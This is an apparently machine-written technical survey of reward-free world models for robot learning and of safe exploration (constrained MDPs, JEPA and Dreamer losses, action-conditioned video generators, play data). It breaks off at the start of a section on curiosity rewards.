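# Reward-free world models for robot learning and safe exploration in the physical world

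## What a world model is and what training without rewards means

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. A robot can use one to compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. Most robot learning starts with a specific task. Engineers write a reward, which is a number that scores how well the task is going, or record demonstrations for the robot to copy. A world model can be trained without either, by comparing its predictions with what happens next. Reward-free training is attractive because engineers can train the model before they choose a task.

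If a robot collects experience by trying things out, some attempts will go wrong, and in the physical world a failed attempt can break an object or hurt somebody. Safe exploration means gathering new experience while meeting a safety requirement throughout. Whether removing the reward makes that easier or harder depends a good deal on what "reward-free" means, and researchers use the term for at least three different things.

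*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces world models through the cognitive science of the 1960s and the control theory of the 1970s. It attributes their recent revival to large video generators and to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward) that uses a learned model of the environment.

### A robot arm at a kitchen table

A robot arm might work at a kitchen table with a cup near the edge. A person sometimes reaches in without warning to take the cup or move a plate.

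The state is everything physical that affects what happens next, including the angles of the arm's joints, where the cup is and how full it is, and where the person's hand is and how fast it is moving. The robot has only observations of the state, such as a camera image and the readings of its joint sensors. As Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, the robot therefore has to act on the history of its observations and actions, or on some summary of that history. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the cup, for example, only earlier frames show that there is a cup.

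An action is the command a robot issues at one step. For an arm with a gripper, seven numbers are enough: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what the robot observes. The reward is a score for each step. For clearing the table, it might be 1 when the cup reaches the sink and 0 at every other step.

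### Encoder and predictor

A world model has two parts. An encoder compresses the history $h_t$ into a latent state, a compact list of numbers:

$$z_t = e(h_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. A predictor then gives the probability of each possible next latent state, for whatever action the robot might take:

$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

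*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses this same division. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows the predictor to output more, including the next observation, the reward and a safety cost. Some predictors return a single best guess instead of probabilities. In every case, the output can be fed back in as input with another action. Repeating this produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of future states that the model generates without moving the real arm.

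A world model's predictions must depend on the robot's action. A video generator might produce a convincing clip of an arm passing a cup, with the cup upright at the end, whichever command the robot was about to send. Hou and colleagues do not count such a generator as a world model, since it cannot help anyone choose between commands. A physics simulator does respond to commands, so the line between it and a world model is blurrier. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by what one has to trust. For a simulator built from equations, one can state the conditions under which the equations hold, whereas a learned model is only as good as its data and its ability to generalise from them.

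The latent state also leaves out information that can matter for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting the reward and still differ in something the robot needs to know to choose the safe action. At the kitchen table, that could be whether the cup holds hot tea. An encoder trained only to predict progress at wiping up crumbs can discard this information because it doesn't help with the prediction. Training without rewards has the advantage of removing this reason for discarding it, but the information may still be lost because the encoder has to discard most of what the camera records.

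### Three uses of the model

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways to use predictions in decisions. One is planning, in which the robot runs candidate action sequences through the model and executes the start of the best one. The robot keeps using the model while its real arm moves, so a wrong prediction can cause a wrong movement within seconds.

A policy can also train on rollouts generated by the model and then run on the robot without it. The model's mistakes may still affect how the robot acts, because the policy learned from the model's predictions.

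The third use is evaluation, which means estimating how good an existing policy is before a robot tries it on the real cup. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a small test of this on three tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with 5 real trials and 11 imagined ones for each policy and task. Both of the world models compared tended to make the tasks easier than they were in reality. The samples are tiny, but this kind of error is a safety concern because it can make a policy look more reliable than it is. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats evaluation as a separate problem because a model that produces useful training data or supports planning may still be bad at predicting whether a policy would succeed.

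### What "reward-free" can mean

Sometimes "without rewards" describes the recordings used for training. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a tabletop Franka arm, a common research robot, which people had steered by remote control. They call the video unlabelled. They used only the raw video and the position of the gripper in each frame, and ignored any reward, the type of task, and whether the attempt succeeded. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot.

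A robot that learns from these recordings does no exploring of its own. The human operators took any risks earlier, when they made the recordings. They were working on tasks, even if the training ignores those tasks, and they were presumably careful, slowing the arm near the edge of a table and stopping it when a colleague leaned in. The recordings are therefore reward-free only in the sense that the model receives no scores. They probably contain many failed grasps and very few injuries.

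In reinforcement learning theory, "reward-free" means that the learner collects its data before it receives a reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into an exploration phase, in which the learner acts and observes without receiving rewards, and a planning phase, in which it receives a reward function and must find a good policy from the data it already has. The reward function can be anything, even one an adversary chose to expose gaps in the data, so the learner needs data about nearly everything it could reach.

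Jin and colleagues worked out what this costs. Take an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, and a permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ from the best possible policy. With the reward known in advance, a learner needs on the order of $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Without it, no algorithm can manage in general with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$. The ratio is $S$, so in an environment with a thousand states, not knowing the task multiplies the necessary experience roughly a thousandfold. (A real kitchen has no finite list of states, so the formula is a guide to the shape of the problem and can't supply a number for the arm.)

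The guarantee covers every "significant" state, meaning every state that some policy could reach with probability above a small chosen threshold. It leaves out states that are nearly impossible to reach because they can hardly affect any task. The definition doesn't distinguish between a cup in pieces on the floor and a cup on the shelf. Since the broken cup is a very easy state to reach, an algorithm with this guarantee has to reach it more than once.

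"Reward-free" can also describe what guides the robot's behaviour. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, an agent that seeks out situations in which several small predictors disagree about what will happen next. That disagreement is an intrinsic reward, a score the agent computes for itself, and Plan2Explore maximises it just as any other reinforcement learner would. The agent is reward-free only in the sense that nobody outside supplies the score and the score isn't tied to a task.

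Exploring before the task and exploring for an intrinsic reward often go together. Sekar and colleagues do both, and even the algorithm of Jin and colleagues uses an invented reward of 1 for reaching each state in turn. But the first term refers to when the robot gets its task, while the second refers to what drives its actions until then. A robot that moved its arm at random before anyone gave it a task would be exploring before the task without an intrinsic reward.

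For safety, the biggest difference is between learning from existing recordings and exploring without a task. Learning from recordings removes the robot's own trial and error, while exploration adds to it. An intrinsic reward for uncertainty also directs the arm toward situations whose outcomes the model cannot yet predict.

### The task still has to come from someone

A person still has to supply a goal or a reward at some point, because none of these methods specifies what the robot should do.

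Plan2Explore receives a reward function after it has finished exploring, then trains a policy for that reward inside the world model. Assran and colleagues give the robot a photograph of the desired result, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they also had to supply two intermediate images and switch from one image to the next at fixed times. Zholus and colleagues used only a final image, and their largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials on a real arm.

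A photograph of the cup in the sink, used as a goal image, specifies where the cup should end up but not how fast the arm may swing past somebody's wrist on the way. Rewards have the same problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes how an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats all the others as unimportant. Reward-free training postpones the choice of objective, and the safety requirement has to be added separately.

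### Safe exploration and the safety budget

Amodei and colleagues also defined safe exploration as exploration without "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

Read literally, this allows a robot to break a cup if what it learns is worth the loss. Later work tends to be stricter. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, defines the problem as building agents that respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration from the rest of safe reinforcement learning by requiring every intermediate policy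 to be safe, where ordinarily only the final one must be. They also note that a robot puts nothing real at risk if it does all its learning in an accurate simulator or from a large enough set of recordings, but that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots.

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take from Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process is a model of decision-making in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function $c$, which assigns a measure of harm to each state and action and stays separate from the reward. For a policy $\pi$, write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward in an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost. The problem is then

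$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $d$ is the safety budget. (Wendl and colleagues also discount later steps, so that distant rewards and costs count for less.) Keeping harm out of the reward means that no amount of success at the task can pay for it.

As written, the constraint applies only to the policy that comes out at the end. A robot could knock the cup off the table in each of its first 500 episodes, learn to leave it alone, and satisfy the formula. Safe exploration requires more. If $\pi_n$ is the policy the robot uses in episode $n$, then

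$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n = 1, \dots, N$$

including the first, when the robot knows least. Wendl and colleagues regard this as the crux: poor performance is tolerable while the robot learns, and poor safety isn't.

A limit on expected cost still allows some failures. Suppose the cost is 1 if the cup falls and 0 if it doesn't, and the budget is $d = 0.01$. A policy that drops the cup in one episode out of a hundred is within budget, so it could drop about 20 cups over 2,000 learning episodes without violating the constraint. That may be fine for cups, but it plainly isn't for a person's fingers, where a designer would need a far smaller budget or a different kind of rule. Yang and colleagues use a constraint that has to hold in every state the robot passes through, not just on average.

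The constraint still applies when there is no reward. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies a learner that explores without a reward but knows the cost, and must keep it under the limit in every episode with high probability. Someone therefore still has to specify the cost. Knowing the cost is not enough by itself. Huang and colleagues note that a learner with no information about its surroundings cannot guarantee that it will avoid violations, because it cannot tell which actions cause them. They therefore assume a safe baseline policy, a cautious way of behaving that people already know satisfies the constraint.

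### Ignorance and chance

Much of the work on exploration and safety depends on the model's uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. The arm has never pushed this cup, so the model cannot predict whether it will slide or tip, but a few gentle pushes would provide the missing data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the process itself, such as the moment the person reaches in. Wendl and colleagues model the environment as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t$, where $\omega_t$ is noise that no amount of data can remove. Epistemic uncertainty is about the function $f$, and they represent it as the set of all functions consistent with the data so far.

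A robot exploring to learn should seek out epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce. If it also seeks out aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, it may spend its time watching a person's hand, whose movements never become predictable. A robot trying to avoid harm has to account for both kinds, because a collision caused by chance does just as much damage.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that neither is absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. If a camera shows only the tabletop, the person's hand appears without warning. With a second camera that shows the person's shoulder, the model could learn to anticipate part of that randomness, though it will need more data to do so.

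*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks with more samples of the same kind from uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces therefore also needs qualifying. If the arm explores a locked kitchen for a month, it will learn a great deal about cups but nothing about how people react when a gripper comes towards them. A second month there would not help with that, but an afternoon with someone at the table might.

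## How the model learns to predict without a reward

Without a reward, the model is trained to reduce its prediction error. Any recording of a robot at work supplies the correct answers without anyone having to label it. Engineers have to choose what the model should predict: the next camera image, a compressed code of that image, or a whole video clip. This choice largely determines what information the latent state keeps, and a planner or safety check that works from the latent state can't use anything the encoder left out.

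### Reconstructing the camera image

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model and train a policy inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model is a recurrent state-space model, which splits the latent state $z_t$ into a running memory $m_t$ and a code $u_t$ for the current observation:

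$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & m_t = f(m_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:}\quad & u_t \sim q(u_t \mid m_t, o_t) \\
\text{predictor:}\quad & \hat{u}_t \sim p(u_t \mid m_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat{o}_t \sim p(o_t \mid m_t, u_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Unlike the encoder, the predictor doesn't receive the new camera image. An imagined rollout has no new images, so it uses the predictor's guess $\hat{u}_t$ in place of the encoder's code.

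Without its reward terms, the loss is essentially

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ -\ln p(o_t \mid z_t) + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big) + 0.1 \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big) \Big]$$

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds the camera image poorly, so it favours latent states that keep whatever the image shows. The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to compare the encoder's distribution over codes, $q$, with the predictor's, $p$. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", marks the side that training treats as fixed, so the second term moves the predictor towards the encoder. The third, with a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict.

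An encoder could minimise both KL terms by discarding most of the image. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by not penalising the divergence when it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

Representing a cup that stands still on the kitchen table adds almost nothing to this model's loss, because the memory already contains the cup and the encoder and predictor agree. If a hand reaches in without warning, the predictor could not have predicted it, so encoding the hand raises the KL terms. Keeping the hand in the code lowers the total loss only if the rebuilt image improves by more than this penalty. A hand fills a good part of the picture, so the code probably keeps it, but it might leave out a wisp of steam above the cup.

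Earlier versions of Dreamer needed a different weight on the third term for different environments. Hafner and colleagues explain that complex 3D scenes contain detail that control doesn't need, so a large weight is useful for simplifying the model's representation, while in some games individual pixels matter and a large weight would remove them. They report that the 1-nat allowance and the small weight let one setting work for both. However, a cluttered table with one small hazard has both properties at once, and their benchmarks measured task scores, not whether the model's representation kept such hazards.

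The published version of DreamerV3 trains its world model to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, along with its other objectives. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) show how to remove the reward from this training in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, which compares 24 ways of driving exploration. They let a reward predictor learn from the latent state but block its gradients, the corrections that training sends back through a network, from reaching the world model. They do the same with the intrinsic reward, so curiosity can change the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

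In simulation, Keller and colleagues also replaced the image reconstruction with two alternatives that need no decoder. One was the method of *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which keeps Dreamer's KL terms but trains the latent state to match the encoder's features of the image. Reconstruction generally gave better control, especially from camera images, but the decoder-free models did well when the agent read its joint positions directly.

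### Predicting the next latent state

Reconstruction spends effort on the grain of the tabletop. As Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, points out, two image patches can show the same object and still differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting or compression, and a reconstruction loss has to account for every difference. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) drops the decoder and compares predictions with the code of the next image:

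$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = e(o_{t+1})$$

The model takes the current image and the action as inputs and predicts a latent state. The encoder $e$ produces both the input and the target, so it can reduce the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, such as flickering reflections on a cup.

If the encoder returns the same code for every image, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero, but the code contains no information about the image. This is called representational collapse. A collapsed model has the same latent state for a cup on the table, on the floor or in somebody's hand, so a planner cannot use it to choose between actions that lead to these outcomes.

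The simplest remedy is to freeze an encoder already trained on other images and train only the predictor, so that training cannot collapse the codes. But *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the world model can then represent only what the frozen encoder captures.

Another remedy uses two copies of the encoder. One learns in the usual way, while the other supplies the targets, and its weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first copy's. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from altering the targets directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical support, since it doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective.

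A third approach penalises collapse in the loss itself. PLDM, an earlier model of this kind, needs seven loss terms, and its training is unstable. Maes and colleagues released LeWorldModel in March 2026 with only two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $Z$ is a batch of latent states and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1. SIGReg penalises the batch for departing from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so the method projects the batch onto 1,024 random directions. Each projection is a list of single numbers, and a standard statistical test measures how far that list is from a bell curve. SIGReg is the average of these measurements. It relies on a theorem by Cramér and Wold, according to which two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections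 match. A collapsed encoder does very badly on this test, since every projection is a spike.

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. It did worse than PLDM on the simplest of the four test environments, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect this is because the scene varies in too few ways to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) keeps SIGReg but trains the predictor to directly predict the latent state after one action, two actions and so on, without feeding its own predictions back in. Average success over the four tasks rose from 85.8% to 90.5%.

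Maes and colleagues could also read the block's position accurately from the latent state. When they turned imagined rollouts back into pictures, the overall scene was right, but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were not fully captured. In tests on altered videos, the model's prediction error spiked clearly when objects jumped to a new place, but there was no statistically significant spike when objects suddenly changed colour. Ignoring colour is often convenient for a robot that pushes blocks, but a kitchen robot that did so could miss a hotplate turning from black to red as it heats up.

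### The two training stages of V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, the world model that Assran and colleagues tested on real robot arms, uses a slowly updated encoder in the first stage of training and a frozen encoder in the second.

The first stage uses 22 million internet videos, over a million hours in all, together with a set of still images. There are no actions in this data. Training cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, hides some of them, and asks a predictor for the latent codes of the hidden blocks:

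$$\min \; \lVert P(\Delta, e(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{e}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta$ marks where the gaps are, and $\bar{e}$ is the slowly updated copy of the encoder. Training produces an encoder with up to a billion parameters that captures a great deal about how things look and move, but nothing about what a robot's command would do.

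For the second stage, Assran and colleagues freeze this encoder and train a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They use four-second clips at four frames per second, and the encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of codes. Each frame also comes with seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learns to predict the next frame's codes from the codes, gripper states and actions so far.

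The loss is the sum of two errors of this kind. For the first, called teacher forcing, the predictor always starts from the true codes of the recorded frames. For the second, it takes two steps and uses its output from the first step as the input to the next. The second error matters because in a long rollout the predictor will have only its own outputs to work from, and they will be slightly wrong.

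The training data includes 62 hours of robot recordings, roughly one hour for every 16,000 hours of internet video. The encoder may well have a good code for a falling cup, since cups fall in videos, but the predictor learns which movements make a cup fall only from the robot data. It helps that this data, about 23,000 recordings in total, includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The choice of inputs also affects safety. An arm that squeezes a rigid cup harder without moving produces the same seven numbers as an arm that holds it gently, so the model can't detect the force unless it shows in the image. At four frames per second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres between frames. Zholus and colleagues kept the frozen encoder in RoboJEPA and enlarged the second stage. This addresses the shortage of robot data but still limits the model to what the encoder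 retains.

### Video generators that respond to actions

An action-conditioned video generator returns to pictures, but it predicts a whole clip at once. *KineWorld* (2026) states the task as learning

$$p(o_{1:T} \mid o_0, a_{0:T-1}, \ell)$$

which is the probability of the coming frames given the first frame, the planned actions and an instruction $\ell$ in words.

Many of these models learn by flow matching. A separate network first compresses the recorded clip into a code $x_0$. Training draws random noise $\epsilon$ and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them into $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x_0 + \tau\epsilon$. The generator $v$ then has to predict the direction from the clean clip to the noise:

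$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(x_\tau, \tau \mid o_0, \ell, a_{1:H}) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2$$

The generator produces a video by starting from pure noise and following the predicted direction backwards in small steps. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses this loss to adapt Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and in one variant first trains it on about 1,011 hours of robot data.

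The question in that title is fair, because the loss can become quite small while the generator largely ignores the actions. In a recording where the arm hovers over a cup and the instruction is to pick it up, the arm nearly always picks it up, so the generator can predict most of the ending from the first frame and the instruction, without the actions.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *OpenWAM* that a model can learn to predict without a reward. They first trained a generator on 14,640 hours of video without action labels, then trained models to predict the results of given actions. In one test, the model had to pick the true outcome of an action sequence from 16 outcomes that all began from the same state. A model trained only on demonstrations got 21.1% right, compared with about 6% for guessing. After training that included counterfactual examples, meaning other actions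 from the same starting states, accuracy was 71.3%.

This result makes human operators' caution look less helpful for safety, because the model seems to need examples of the arm going the wrong way to distinguish good commands from bad ones. Such examples are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them with a real cup requires someone to let the arm hit it.

Planning with video is also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts planning with V-JEPA 2-AC at about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for generating pixels under comparable conditions. Video is easier for a person to check, because they can see that a cup has vanished from a generated clip but not from a list of numbers. But Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) warn in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* that a future that looks plausible isn't necessarily one the robot can act on.

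### Enough for the task and too little for safety

Wang and colleagues call a latent state task-sufficient or safety-sufficient depending on which decisions it supports. One way to make the second idea exact uses the cost function $c$. A latent state is sufficient for safety if the full history $h_t$ would add nothing to its predictions of future cost, for any actions the robot might take:

$$p(c_{t+k} \mid z_t, a_{t:t+k}) = p(c_{t+k} \mid h_t, a_{t:t+k})$$

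Task sufficiency is the same condition with the reward in place of the cost, and neither condition implies the other. If a cup of hot tea and an empty cup have the same latent state, every policy, planner or safety check that works from the latent state must treat them alike, so the robot cannot be more careful with the hot tea than with the empty cup.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) aims to find the smallest latent state that is still sufficient for the task. A reward-free model isn't pushed to discard information that a particular task doesn't need, which is the argument for expecting it to keep more of what matters for safety.

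The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both train on rewards, with the reward-free LeWorldModel on three very simple simulated systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart. The reward-trained agents could score well even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps, so a high reward is weak evidence of a good model. But LeWorldModel's predictions were not accurate either. Across the models, velocities were harder to recover from the latent state than positions, particularly when the models learned from images. This matters at the kitchen table, where a robot needs velocity to distinguish a hand resting near the cup from a hand about to grab it.

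One reason a model trained without a reward misses hazards is that they can take up very little of the image. In the 64 by 64 pixel images that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave DreamerV3, a cup six pixels wide and high would cover less than 1% of the picture. If the cup tips over in one recording out of a thousand, its fall affects fewer than one in 100,000 of the pixels that make up the reconstruction loss. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) concludes more generally that, when all pixels count equally, neglecting a small but important part of the state barely increases the loss.

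The same thing happens in video generators that first compress the image. *TOGBench* (2026) studies aerial pictures, where an object less than about 8 pixels across can share a single cell of the compressed grid with its surroundings. In *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), one version of a robot world model stopped showing the object in the gripper while the arm was carrying it, and showed it again only once it was in the basket. The start and end of that prediction look fine, but the object is missing during the carry, which is when a cup would fall.

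For a JEPA, the size of the objects matters less than how much of the picture responds to the robot's actions. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated pushing task with several small objects and trained LeWorldModel on it. The same kind of model solves 98% of PushT trials, but here it succeeded in 3 out of 1,200. Neither the pusher's position nor the objects' could be read from the latent state. Doubling the size of the objects changed nothing. When Strohm and colleagues altered the simulation so that more of the picture responded to the robot's actions, success rose from 0.5% to 53%.

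The proposed explanation is that the encoder can omit an object that rarely moves with almost no increase in prediction error. SIGReg doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the latent states to vary, and variation in the background can meet that requirement. The encoder could therefore omit a cup that nobody touched during the recordings, however large the cup is.

Strohm and colleagues fixed the model by adding an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network predicts the action taken between two consecutive latent states, which forces the encoder to keep information about what the action changed. Success rose to 35% overall and to 16% on the hard pushing tasks. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a further loss that ties the latent states to the recorded physical configuration and motion, and planning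 improved again on all four of the paper's tasks.

This is encouraging for representing the cup, which moves when the arm pushes it, but less so for the person's hand, which moves independently of the arm. Strohm and colleagues note that other researchers use inverse dynamics specifically to keep what the agent controls and discard the rest. A remedy that makes the model better at pushing cups could therefore leave it no better at representing a person's fingers.

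Some hazards don't appear in the encoder's input. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real Franka arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and required the wax to stay below 72°C. They trained one Dreamer model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and thermal images, and gave each a safety filter meant to lift the pan in time. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with thermal images, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

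The camera images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while thermal images removed 80%. A routine check might have missed this problem, because a simple classifier using the camera images correctly labelled 87% of moments as safe or unsafe. That accuracy is misleading because most moments were safe.

Kim and colleagues partly solved this problem for a robot with only an ordinary camera by training the model to predict the thermal image as well as the visible one. The arm then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, apparently because the model had learned that lifting cools the wax. But it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the arm with a thermal camera, because it still could not measure the wax's temperature. The method needs no task reward, but someone must decide beforehand that temperature matters.

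Their second experiment resembles the cup problem. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty, using a world model built on image features, with or without a touch sensor in the gripper. For more than half of the movements that spilled rice, the camera-only model had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill. Kim and colleagues then made both versions cautious enough that only 14% of trials with a full bottle ended in a spill. In trials with an empty bottle, the version with touch blocked the pouring motion 40% of the time, compared with 82% for the camera-only version, which could not tell an empty bottle from a full one.

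## How a robot gathers experience before it has a task

A world model can predict a cup's fall only if its training data contain falls, or events similar enough to generalise from. Before a robot has a task, the data can come from people steering it, from its own undirected play, or from exploration driven by an intrinsic reward. These sources differ a good deal in how many failures they record.

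### Recordings made by people

People who steer a robot arm through a task usually succeed, so their demonstrations contain few failures. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for a video world model, using a real arm and three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a polar bear to put in it, two blocks, and a towel. Operators recorded six hours of demonstrations and six hours of free play, in which they handled the objects without a task. The robot also played by itself for 30 hours. The researchers then trained copies of the same video generator on the different kinds of data.

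The test used more than 500 clips of over 20 policies running, and annotators sorted the clips by what happened. Each model generated the rest of a clip from its opening frames and the recorded actions. The table gives the error as LPIPS, which uses a neural network to score how different two images look, so lower is better.

| What happened in the clip | Demonstrations (6 h) | Human play (6 h) | Robot play (6 h) | Robot play (30 h) |
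|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, the error on successful attempts is almost the same whether the data comes from robot play or demonstrations. Compared with demonstrations, robot play lowers the error by about 18% for missed grasps and by 13–14% for slips and collisions.

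When the models trained on human data made mistakes, the most common was "hallucinated success", in which the generated video shows the task working although the real attempt failed. This error is bad for a safety check because the model would predict a secure grip when the cup is about to slip. More demonstrations improved these models only slightly, while the model trained on robot play was still improving at 30 hours.

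Yin and colleagues also used the models to estimate the success rates of 18 policies, and ran each one 20 times on the real arm for comparison. The robot-play model's estimates correlated with the real rates at 0.88. Although human play looks like a reasonable compromise in the table, the human-play model often produced blurry predictions and gave the poorest estimates, perhaps because people at play move the arm in ways that no policy does, and varied data helps only if it resembles what the robot will later do.

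### Robots that play on their own

In 2018, Frederik Ebert, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and three colleagues described visual foresight, in which a robot collects its own training data, learns to predict what its camera will show and plans with those predictions. Sekar and colleagues point out that this work relied on random exploration, which makes it hard to extend to tasks with many steps. An arm that moves at random will sometimes bump into a cup, but it will hardly ever pick the cup up, carry it across the table and put it down.

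*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) tested random motion on a real robot hand with 22 joints holding a cube. Random joint movements never brought the cube within 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) of a target orientation in two minutes, whereas a random walk of the cube's orientation, matched to a realistic turning speed, did so in 11.4% of trials.

A play policy did better. This network imitates a few minutes of a person playing with the cube through a sensor glove, and it reached the target in 38.3% of trials without any information about what the target was. The policy can play unaided for hours and supply the data for a world model. The model's predictions on unseen data improved steadily as the real recordings grew from half an hour to five hours.

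He and colleagues wrote no explicit safety rules into this policy. They rely on imitation to carry over the person's safe habits because they consider these easier to demonstrate than to write down. This reduces coverage, since a policy that imitates careful play will mostly repeat it and rarely try what the person avoided.

Yin and colleagues use a different approach that produces more mistakes. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, uses an image of the table to propose an instruction such as "push the object forward". A second model, trained to follow instructions, then moves the arm. Yin and colleagues deliberately vary the wording because an unusual verb or object name makes the second model behave less predictably, and the resulting slips and missed grasps are useful data.

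The system ran unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. Limits on each joint prevented drastic movements, and when an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model issued a command to bring it back. The data therefore contain many slips and collisions, but presumably no people or broken dishes.

Play is also repetitive. Yin and colleagues report that most of their recordings consist of very similar movements and that interesting events are rare. They suggest that future systems should prioritize interactions the model is uncertain about. Curiosity methods try to do this by using the model's errors or uncertainty as an intrinsic reward.

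### Prediction error as a reward

The simplest curiosity reward is the model's prediction error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

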